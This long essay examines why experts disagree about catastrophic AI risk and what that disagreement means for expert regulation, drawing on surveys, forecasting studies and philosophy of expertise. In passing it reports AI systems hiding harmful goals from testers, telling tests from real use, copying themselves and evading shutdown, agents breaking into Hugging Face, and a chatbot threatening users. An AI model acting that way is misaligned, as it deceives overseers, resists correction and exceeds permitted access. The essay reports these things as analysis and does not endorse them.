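A system that hides harmful goals while testers are watching would pass the same tests as a system that has none. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether testers find it. This is useful, but it only shows that testers can find the kinds of goal that researchers know how to plant. Yampolskiy adds that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software behaves as specified, can never give complete certainty, least of all for a system that modifies itself. Amodei is more hopeful, since the testing he proposes makes sense only if competent testers can usually detect a dangerous system.

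Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, argues mainly that problems with AI can be corrected. According to Koçak and colleagues, he and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, which leaves time to fix problems. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that nobody gains a lasting lead and well-behaved AI systems can contain bad ones. Yampolskiy replies that a mistake on this scale allows no second attempt. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the argument for AI risk at roughly the same step as LeCun, because they expect AI to take decades to spread, which gives institutions that long to adapt.

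Field's respondents also disagreed sharply about whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Thirty-five per cent agreed that they can. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement averaged 2.93 among academics and 1.29 among safety researchers.

Whether developers will act on warnings depends more on companies and governments than on AI systems. Pessimists point to commercial pressure and international rivalry. Amodei wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, which would matter less if he trusted every company to stop by itself. A company's past behaviour is relevant evidence, but its record with small risks may be a poor guide to what it would do with its most valuable product.

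Altman and Brockman's worry about perfectly aligned systems doesn't depend on the chain, and neither does the risk that people will deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe. Critics such as Gebru and Torres mostly object to the whole subject as a distraction from present harms.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute designed a study to find out which of these differences explain why experts still disagree. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents are asked to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

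In April and May 2023 the Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people seriously concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

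The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays arguing for concern about AI, and they questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Members of the two groups also held about 35 one-hour video calls with a moderator, in which they had to summarise each other's position.

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had told them.

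Such small movements may be normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and about 41 per cent gave more complicated answers.

Misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. At the end, the participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents wrote. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

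Definitions explain a little more of the disagreement. The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A world in which AI ruled over billions of people would not count. But when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median estimate was 32 per cent and the sceptics' was 1 per cent.

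#### Questions that could narrow the gap

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that could be answered by 2030 and might bring the two groups closer. They tested 33 in short forecasts and a few in more depth. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can spread copies of themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the outside world. It was the question most likely to reduce disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

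Learning whether METR had reported these abilities by the deadline would still not reduce the disagreement by much. Rosenberg and colleagues work through a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent, and Yael put it at 22.9 per cent. If METR reported these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 per cent and Blake's to just 0.22 per cent, leaving them further apart. If the deadline passed without such a report, Yael's estimate would drop to 19.4 per cent and Blake's would barely move. On average, weighted by how likely they thought each outcome was, the answer would narrow the gap by about one percentage point, or 5 per cent.

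Most of the expected agreement would come from the concerned participants becoming less worried if nothing happens. Few sceptics expected to be alarmed, because the median sceptic gave METR only a 1 per cent chance of finding the abilities. If METR did find them, that sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent.

Part of this result follows from probability theory. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who now says 0.1 per cent can therefore expect at most a one in ten chance of saying 1 per cent or higher in 2030. The organisers also asked about each question separately, so the study doesn't show how several surprises together would change the estimates.

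For both the concerned group and the sceptics, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the concerned group's median would fall from 25 to 6 per cent. A theoretical solution to alignment that convinced a panel of that group's choosing would lower the median to 2 per cent. Neither would change the sceptics' median. The sceptics wanted to know whether other superforecasters would become more worried, and they gave real demonstrations of harmful behaviour more weight than theory. This disagreement about which experts to believe, and about whether a theoretical argument is evidence, comes close to what Fogelin described.

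The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after people arrived. Both groups used the same form of argument. Sceptics listed the many things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and concerned participants listed the many things that would have to go right for it to survive. Five independent steps with an even chance each give a total probability of about 3 per cent, whether they lead to extinction or survival, so the calculation can't be used to decide which outcome to treat as the default.

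#### The next thousand years

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the death of half of humanity because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median probability of at least one such outcome was 40 per cent in the concerned group and 30 per cent among the sceptics. Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

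Much of the disagreement is about timing. The evidence for this is limited, because nobody has a record of forecasting centuries ahead, as many of the participants admitted. Agreement about the year 3000 also does little to help an agency decide whether a company may release a model next month.

One sceptic's view may matter more to such an agency. This participant saw no reason for policy to respond differently to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying, because both were far too high. Several others called their own low estimates worrying. Two experts can give very different probabilities and still agree on the rule. But the concerned participants' estimates are high enough to justify stopping AI development altogether, and few people would support that if the probability were 0.12 per cent.

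### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Field's simpler explanation is that many sceptics haven't come across the research. He emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10 per cent replied. Their beliefs formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. People in the other saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

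Most respondents (78 per cent in Field's abstract, 77 per cent in his detailed results) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two groups must overlap, so a fair number of respondents think the risks deserve concern but are generally overstated.

In his abstract, Field gives his best-known figure, writing that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In his detailed results, however, 21 per cent is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. About 16 per cent knew a little about it, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

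Respondents who knew more about safety concepts tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field infers that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If he is right, reading that research would do much to reduce disagreement among experts.

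Causation could also run the other way. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety, and some make it their job, while those who find the risks implausible soon stop reading. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey, so they had chosen the subject. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

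Field's own experiment is evidence for self-selection. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about AI or other new technologies, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe. None of the texts changed the participants' opinions much. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project spent 80 hours on it and raised their estimate of the risk by only 0.02 percentage points.

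Vocabulary is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Half of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation, although most barely knew the technical term for the idea. The most worried participants knew slightly less about standard machine-learning methods than the others, so a sceptic could just as easily blame their worry on ignorance of engineering. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the low estimates in large surveys, where many respondents may never have thought hard about the question, but it cannot explain the views of sceptics who know the arguments well.

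### The incidents of 2026

Many sceptics have said they would respond to real events more than to theory. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of the studies so far can show whether this changed many minds, because the latest AI Impacts survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts and the podcast interviews all came before it.

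Participants in the 2023 project recorded how they would interpret AI systems that could act on their own outside the laboratory. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James, saw reasons not to be alarmed, since the abilities might be weak, nothing would require the AI to harm anyone, and people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards. One concerned participant would have added 10 percentage points to an estimate of 35 per cent because danger had come sooner than expected. Another, called Zoe, said that such a finding would make her "a bit less worried about risk", because it would show that evaluators were good enough to catch such behaviour.

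The break-in is open to the same range of responses. Someone who expects AI systems to pursue their own goals can count it as an early case, while someone who regards them as tools can treat it as a failure that better security would prevent. It also falls short of the events that the sceptics said would alarm them most. If AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3 per cent, still far below the concerned group's 20 per cent.

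It is unclear whether the break-in influenced the calls for tighter limits that Amodei, Altman and Brockman made on 30 November or confirmed what they already thought. A break-in alone would not meet the conditions of the forecasters' question that narrowed the gap most in 2023. METR or a similar group would also have to find, by 31 December 2030, that the models can copy themselves and evade shutdown.

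## Whether disagreement defeats the claim of settled knowledge

Eight weeks of argument barely moved either side in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. Critics of delegation can build a short argument on results like that one:

1. An expert body should get a decision only if it has settled knowledge to apply to it.
2. Knowledge about AI catastrophe is not settled.
3. So an expert body should not get decisions about AI catastrophe.

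The second premise looks well supported, since the two groups' median estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100 at the end of the project. But a regulator has to decide whether to adopt a rule, and two experts who give very different probabilities may still want the same rule, depending partly on what it costs.

### When disagreement changes the decision

Suppose a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units has probability p, and a rule that costs society C units would halve that probability. The rule would save 500p units on average, so it is worth adopting if 500p exceeds C. One camp puts p at 0.1 per cent and expects the rule to save half a unit, while another puts p at 20 per cent and expects it to save 100 units.

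| Cost of the rule | The rule pays if p is above | Camp at 0.1% | Camp at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | adopts | adopts |
| 10 | 2% | rejects | adopts |
| 150 | 30% | rejects | rejects |

The camps' estimates differ by a factor of 200 in every row, but the camps choose differently only when the rule costs 10 units. Such decision-relevant disagreement is the only kind that poses a problem for delegation. A panel with members from both camps would unanimously adopt the cheapest rule and reject the most expensive one, however many seats each camp had. On the 10-unit rule, the larger camp would decide the outcome.

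Real proposals are hard to place in the table, because nobody has measured their costs against the cost of a catastrophe. A duty to report serious incidents probably costs little enough for the top row. Licensing every frontier model could easily belong in the middle, where the camps would split over any rule that cost between 0.5 and 100 units. The agreement against the 150-unit rule is also fragile, because an expert who put the risk at 90 per cent, as a few do, would expect that rule to save 450 units and would want it.

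### When the camps also disagree about the rule

So far both camps have agreed that the rule halves the risk, but in practice they often disagree about that too. A rule that removes a share r of the risk is worth adopting when 1,000 × p × r exceeds C, and each camp may have its own estimate of r.

Suppose the 10-unit rule is a licensing scheme. The most pessimistic experts doubt that approving models one at a time would achieve much. If the camp at 20 per cent thinks that licensing removes only 2 per cent of the risk, it expects to save 4 units and rejects the scheme. The sceptics reject it too, but they want to leave companies alone, while the pessimists want a ban.

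Even a rule that costs very little can fail to win support from both camps. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise "nonproliferation", their word for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that such policies make society more fragile, because many products would depend on a few models with the same weaknesses. A sceptic who agreed might expect a ban on open-weight models to raise the risk by half, from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent. That would add 0.5 units of expected harm, so the sceptic would oppose the ban even if it cost nothing to impose.

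The conflict also runs the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that encouraging open-source AI, which they favour as a defence against ordinary misuse, could lead to a superintelligence that nobody controls. They conclude that a compromise between the camps is unlikely to work.

The camps can also support the same rule for other reasons. Many people who doubt that AI will cause extinction expect it to cause smaller disasters. If the 10-unit rule also halved a 50 per cent chance of losing 50 units in such a disaster, it would save a further 12.5 units on average, and both camps would adopt it even if they still disagreed about extinction.

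The size of the loss also matters, and it is partly a value judgement, since some people count everyone who might ever have been born. If the loss is a million units instead of 1,000, even the 150-unit rule is worthwhile at a probability of 0.03 per cent, and both camps adopt it. If the loss is infinite, any rule with any chance of helping is worthwhile, however burdensome. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, consider the reasoning sound in theory but doubt that it has clear implications for AI. Powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its possible benefits could be as unlimited as its harms.

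### What experts agree on

Experts from opposite camps have tried to find out how much they agree on issues other than the probability of extinction. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three people who expect AI to transform the world within a decade, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Those three had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, wrote the first draft after talking to both sides. Some of the group had attended a two-day workshop that July to look for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none.

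Both sides accept that alignment is unsolved and that current AI systems should not control critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They want frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to test models during training as well as at the end. They support stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside researchers. They think governments need enough technical expertise to follow the industry and can help evaluate models. They also think rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, so the public should learn quickly about safety incidents and test results.

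An AI regulator would spend much of its time on work of this kind. But the signatories left open what should happen when a model fails an audit, who should decide, and whether developers should need a licence. They also didn't discuss how companies should protect their models from theft. Their agreement therefore gives more support to a body that tests and reports than to one that can block a release.

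The common ground may also be temporary. Both sides expected that strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, would probably not arrive before 2029. They agreed that if it did arrive within a decade, it would not be a normal technology. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, predicted that within two to ten years AI would start improving itself in a loop that made their opponents' assumptions about its limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other bottlenecks to slow any such loop, but they have conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that the loop starting would make this more likely. An expert body that relied on the common ground would have the least guidance once the loop began.

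The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, et al., 2026) had much wider participation. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Kapoor was one of the writers, and Narayanan and Hinton were senior advisers. Their participation shows that people from rival camps can work together on a summary of the evidence. It is weaker evidence that they agree with every finding, because the report includes a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it.

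Independent testing is among the measures that both camps most readily accept, but its results are becoming harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues find that models now often distinguish tests from real use, and they warn that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

Experts also broadly agree that governments have a role. Saeri and colleagues report that the Delphi panel assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But someone can hold regulators responsible without wanting an unelected body to make the final decision.

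Fisher and Severini offer a reason why agreement is easier on these matters. Policy debates about incident monitoring and model evaluation are mostly about what current technology can do, which technical experts can investigate, whereas debates about AGI depend on beliefs about history.

Agreement among experts has not always led to legislation. Winter and Bullock note that California and New York require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they have yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or safe harbours. They blame the federal government's difficulty with ordinary lawmaking. On these questions, at least, expert disagreement was not the main obstacle.

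### Whether an expert body needs settled knowledge

The claim that knowledge about AI is settled gives only weak support for delegating decisions to experts. If that knowledge were completely settled, a legislature could write it into a statute and would have little need for experts afterwards. A body with discretion is most useful when knowledge keeps changing, because it can usually revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a law.

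Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, base their proposal on this advantage. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now and build the ability to regulate well later, including expert staff, powers to obtain information from companies, capacity to test models, and legal definitions that regulators can update without a new statute. Their example of a law written too early is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to anticipate the problems of home taping. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They also argue that hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits until the dangers are unmistakable will probably start too late.

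Their argument only partly answers the first premise. A flexible body can respond quickly to new evidence, but experts may interpret the same evidence in opposite ways, as participants in the 2023 project did. A body that often revises its rules could therefore move in either direction, depending on its members.

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, because a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money. This argument also depends on believing there is a real possibility that AI will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which sceptics may not accept. It resembles Pascal's wager, although Winter and Bullock apply it only to public money and treat harm to innovation as a serious drawback.

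If experts were denied the decision, a minister, a legislature or the companies themselves would have to make it under the same uncertainty, since none of them knows the probability any better. Voters can remove a minister, which may be a good reason to prefer one, but that reason is separate from the lack of settled knowledge.

A defender of regulation can also argue that the disagreement itself is a reason to take precautions. An official who cannot tell which camp is right might give each an even chance. The average of their estimates, 0.1 and 20 per cent, is about 10 per cent, well above the 2 per cent at which the 10-unit rule becomes worthwhile. Even if the official gave the worried camp only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the average would be 2.1 per cent, still just enough to justify the rule.

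This kind of averaging lets the higher estimate dominate. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80 per cent chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. People would ask for their evidence, and nobody would average their figure with everyone else's. So disagreement is a reason for precaution only if there is already some reason to take the worried camp seriously. The result also depends on how the official averages the estimates. The geometric mean gives extreme values less weight, and for 0.1 and 20 per cent it is about 1.4 per cent, so an official who used it would reject the rule.

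### The case against using the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that no figure for p is good enough to use in a calculation like this. They start from the political principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike someone who gives odds on a horse race, an official who acts on a forecaster's probability owes the public an explanation, and the forecaster has to supply it.

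Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The most common is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. An insurer's estimate will vary with the events it counts, but perhaps by only 20 per cent. For AI, forecasters have used the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

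Forecasters can also calculate from a theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how much rarer the larger ones are. We have no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but these estimates don't address whether people would lose control of it.

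That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork. They cite the 2022 tournament, where AI specialists spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, a quarter of them put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25 per cent or lower, and another quarter put it at 12 per cent or higher.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent forecasting record would not show that someone's estimates of AI risk deserve trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95 per cent chance of scoring higher under a common scoring rule. Someone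 who exaggerated tiny risks ten-thousandfold could therefore have a nearly perfect record.

The number is so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, which adds a lot of random variation to the comparison. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, roughly a thousand would be enough, and a large tournament could ask that many. But Narayanan and Kapoor also object that skill at predicting rare wars or bank failures might not carry over to superintelligence, and that objection would still apply.

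Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how officials interpret the numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15 per cent. They would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

A reader commenting on the essay raised a further problem. To judge a rule, an official needs to know the risk both with and without it. For climate change, the situation without a rule is clear enough, because companies would have no reason to limit emissions unless asked. AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what its users want is also part of making a good product. An expert's 20 per cent risk estimate therefore already includes a guess about how much safety work companies will do without a rule.

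Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* they recommend early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. In their 2026 essay they favour protecting hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks and screening orders for synthetic biological materials. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years. These tools are freely available, and defenders have benefited from them.

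The same essay argues that a stricter measure needs an especially strong justification if it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens companies instead of those who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. Licensing has at least the first two features. The essay objects less to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. It argues that keeping the best models from the public gains only a few months, because open-weight models are not far behind.

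Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations are not justified under both views. They want governments to encourage open models and to have several regulators, ideally competing, instead of one. They admit that these measures might make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. This is a bet that their view of AI is more likely to be right, and an expert worried about superintelligence could reasonably refuse to make it.

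### Whether inaction also rests on an estimate

Their critics reply that doing nothing also depends on an estimate of the risk, even if that estimate is as vague as "negligible". A government that weighs costs against benefits and rejects the 10-unit rule is implicitly treating p as below 2 per cent. It doesn't need to know whether p is 5 or 15 per cent, but it has to judge whether p is above 2 per cent.

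Another reader argued similarly in the comments on the 2024 essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary, let alone that the restrictions would probably increase the risk, as the essay claims. The reader thought a good policy should also help on balance if the risk turns out to be high.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, so only they have to defend their probabilities. This principle is coherent, but it amounts to a judgement that needless restriction is a worse mistake than needless risk. Governments don't apply it everywhere, since a company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to compare AI with encryption software. The US government once restricted encryption exports for fear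 of helping criminals, but it later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The camps disagree about which comparison suits AI better.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence is not neutral, because the evidence is biased. Researchers find it easier to study harms that have happened before and are simple to measure. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986, and that record had led engineers to neglect warnings. Companies also choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

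Casper and colleagues add that people who wanted to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s, and on climate change around 1990, also said the science was too uncertain. All these cases ended badly, though, so they can't show how often a warning proves justified. Winter and Bullock mention an example on the other side, where excessive regulation of nuclear power has arguably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths because countries kept burning dirtier fuels.

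Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that help people identify and study the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend "evidence-seeking policies" and would consider how any AI rule would affect the evidence when judging it. Such rules probably impose a small enough burden for both camps to accept. But an agency that has to rule on a particular model next month cannot wait for the evidence they produce. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma," in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

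## How non-experts can choose among disagreeing experts

An official who has to rule on an AI model before the evidence is available will ask experts for advice, and the experts may well disagree. Working out who is right seems to require knowledge the official lacks. Voters face the same problem when one candidate promises to ban superintelligence and another promises to leave AI companies alone.

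In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) compares a non-expert choosing between disagreeing experts to a juror hearing two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence that allow similar checks on intellectual experts: the arguments they offer, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

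### The arguments on each side

Goldman calls a claim "esoteric" if only specialists can check it and "exoteric" if anyone can. Most steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, so a novice can seldom judge the argument itself but can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts all the evidence her opponent offers, and he never rebuts hers, she probably knows more about the subject. Goldman admits that novices can easily misread this sign, because well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

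Debates about AI risk are rarely one-sided. LeCun and Yampolskiy each have an answer to the other's main points, and both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project knew their opponents' arguments well. Watching experts argue would help a minister screen out people who barely know the subject, but not choose between the camps.

Non-experts can judge some steps in the argument, though. A minister may know more than a machine-learning researcher about whether a company would hold back its most valuable product after a bad test result, or whether governments would react in time to a warning. An expert's estimate of catastrophe includes guesses about both. The minister can ask for those guesses and correct them, even without being able to judge the expert's beliefs about alignment.

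### Counting experts

Goldman argues that the support of other experts doesn't always give a novice more reason to believe one of two rivals, though siding with the majority seems sensible. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they always give the same answers, but their agreement gives a novice no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

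A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a novice thinks it equally likely that a new AI model can or can't help an amateur make a pathogen. A teacher who gets 70 per cent of such questions right says that it can, so the novice should now put the chance at 70 per cent, or odds of 7 to 3. Each further expert who agrees multiplies those odds by a ratio:

P(this expert agrees, if the teacher is right) ÷ P(this expert agrees, if the teacher is wrong)

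Someone who always copies the teacher agrees whether the teacher is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their agreement doesn't change the odds that the teacher is right. An independent expert with the same 70 per cent accuracy agrees 70 per cent of the time if the teacher is right and 30 per cent of the time if the teacher is wrong, so their agreement more than doubles the odds.

| Who else agrees with the teacher | Chance that the teacher is right |
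|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% |
| Ten students who always copy the teacher | 70% |
| Ten students who copy nine times in ten and otherwise judge for themselves | 78% |
| One independent expert | 84% |
| Ten independent experts | 99.99% |

Agreement from ten students who mostly copy their teacher is weaker evidence than agreement from one colleague who checked the question independently. Goldman points out that even a student who agrees with the teacher only 40 per cent of the time adds no evidence if that agreement is just as likely when the teacher is wrong as when the teacher is right.

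The majority view can therefore be less likely to be right. If three independent experts disagreed with the teacher and the ten copying students, the vote would be eleven to three, but the teacher would have only about a 16 per cent chance of being right.

Nobody knows how independent the experts on AI risk are, but there are reasons to doubt that each expert's opinion deserves full weight as independent evidence. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from a single fellowship programme, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament argued in teams, and machine-learning researchers attend the same few conferences. The surveys also show no majority view for non-experts to follow.

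Goldman thinks that the number of experts on each side may be a fair guide when nearly all the other experts agree. On AI, the best candidates for such agreement are measures that rival camps both support, such as outside testing of models and protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor reached those recommendations from a view of AI that Kokotajlo and Lifland reject, so agreement between the two pairs is probably stronger evidence than agreement among the same number of experts from one camp.

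Levy objects that outsiders can't judge independence either. Scientists have to rely on one another, and even a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. Only someone who knows the field can tell when scientists rely on each other too much. People who reject mainstream climate science know that most climate scientists disagree with them, so they accuse those scientists of groupthink, and a novice can't easily check the accusation. Either side of the AI risk debate could be accused of groupthink in the same way.

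### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A university that awards a doctorate certifies that the holder has mastered the methods and facts its staff consider fundamental. A doctorate is weak evidence of expertise if the field is unreliable. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals have far less expertise than their qualifications suggest.

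It is unclear which field's credentials should identify an expert on AI risk. Machine-learning researchers know how models learn, and security specialists know how people attack computer systems. Social scientists study how institutions cope with new technology, and philosophers study how to weigh the interests of people who do not yet exist. A forecast of catastrophe draws on all four fields, and no qualification covers them all. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts make confident judgements outside their own field, and almost anyone who gives a single probability of catastrophe has to do some of it.

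Credentials are a better guide to which experts to trust when officials split a question into narrower ones. A security specialist's qualifications give officials good reason to trust their judgment on whether a model can break into a bank, but little reason to trust it on whether society would recover from the attack. Even within a single field, credentials won't settle the dispute over loss of control, because Hinton and LeCun both have outstanding credentials in machine learning and reach opposite conclusions.

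An expert's interests are easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. If one expert has a stake in the answer and the rival has none, a novice with no other evidence should trust the rival.

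Disputes about AI seldom allow such a clean comparison. Employees of frontier developers have money at stake, and people who study catastrophic risk depend on funders who take the risk seriously. It can even be hard to tell whether a claim serves the speaker's interest. A chief executive who warns that AI is dangerous might be speaking against the company's interest, which would make the warning more credible, or might want rules that shut out competitors, as Andreessen suspects.

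Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because other experts can't expose them. For example, researchers who compete for grants may habitually overstate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. This could happen among people who study AI catastrophe or among those who build AI, whose funding depends on AI's promise.

### Track records

Goldman considers past success perhaps the best evidence, because novices can later check some claims that they can't judge at first. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that this person has expertise, without understanding the method. A correct answer is most impressive when there were many possible answers, as when engineers found a way to land a spacecraft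 on the moon.

Nobody can have a track record of predicting human extinction. Some people have one for predicting AI progress, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's work, neither the worried nor the sceptical experts were more accurate about the near future.

Goldman suggests that once non-experts have identified a few proven experts, they can also trust the people those experts train and recommend. A minister could find the best forecasters of AI progress and ask whom they believe about catastrophe. However, the participants in the 2023 project mostly trusted people like themselves, so the first adviser would probably recommend people from their own camp.

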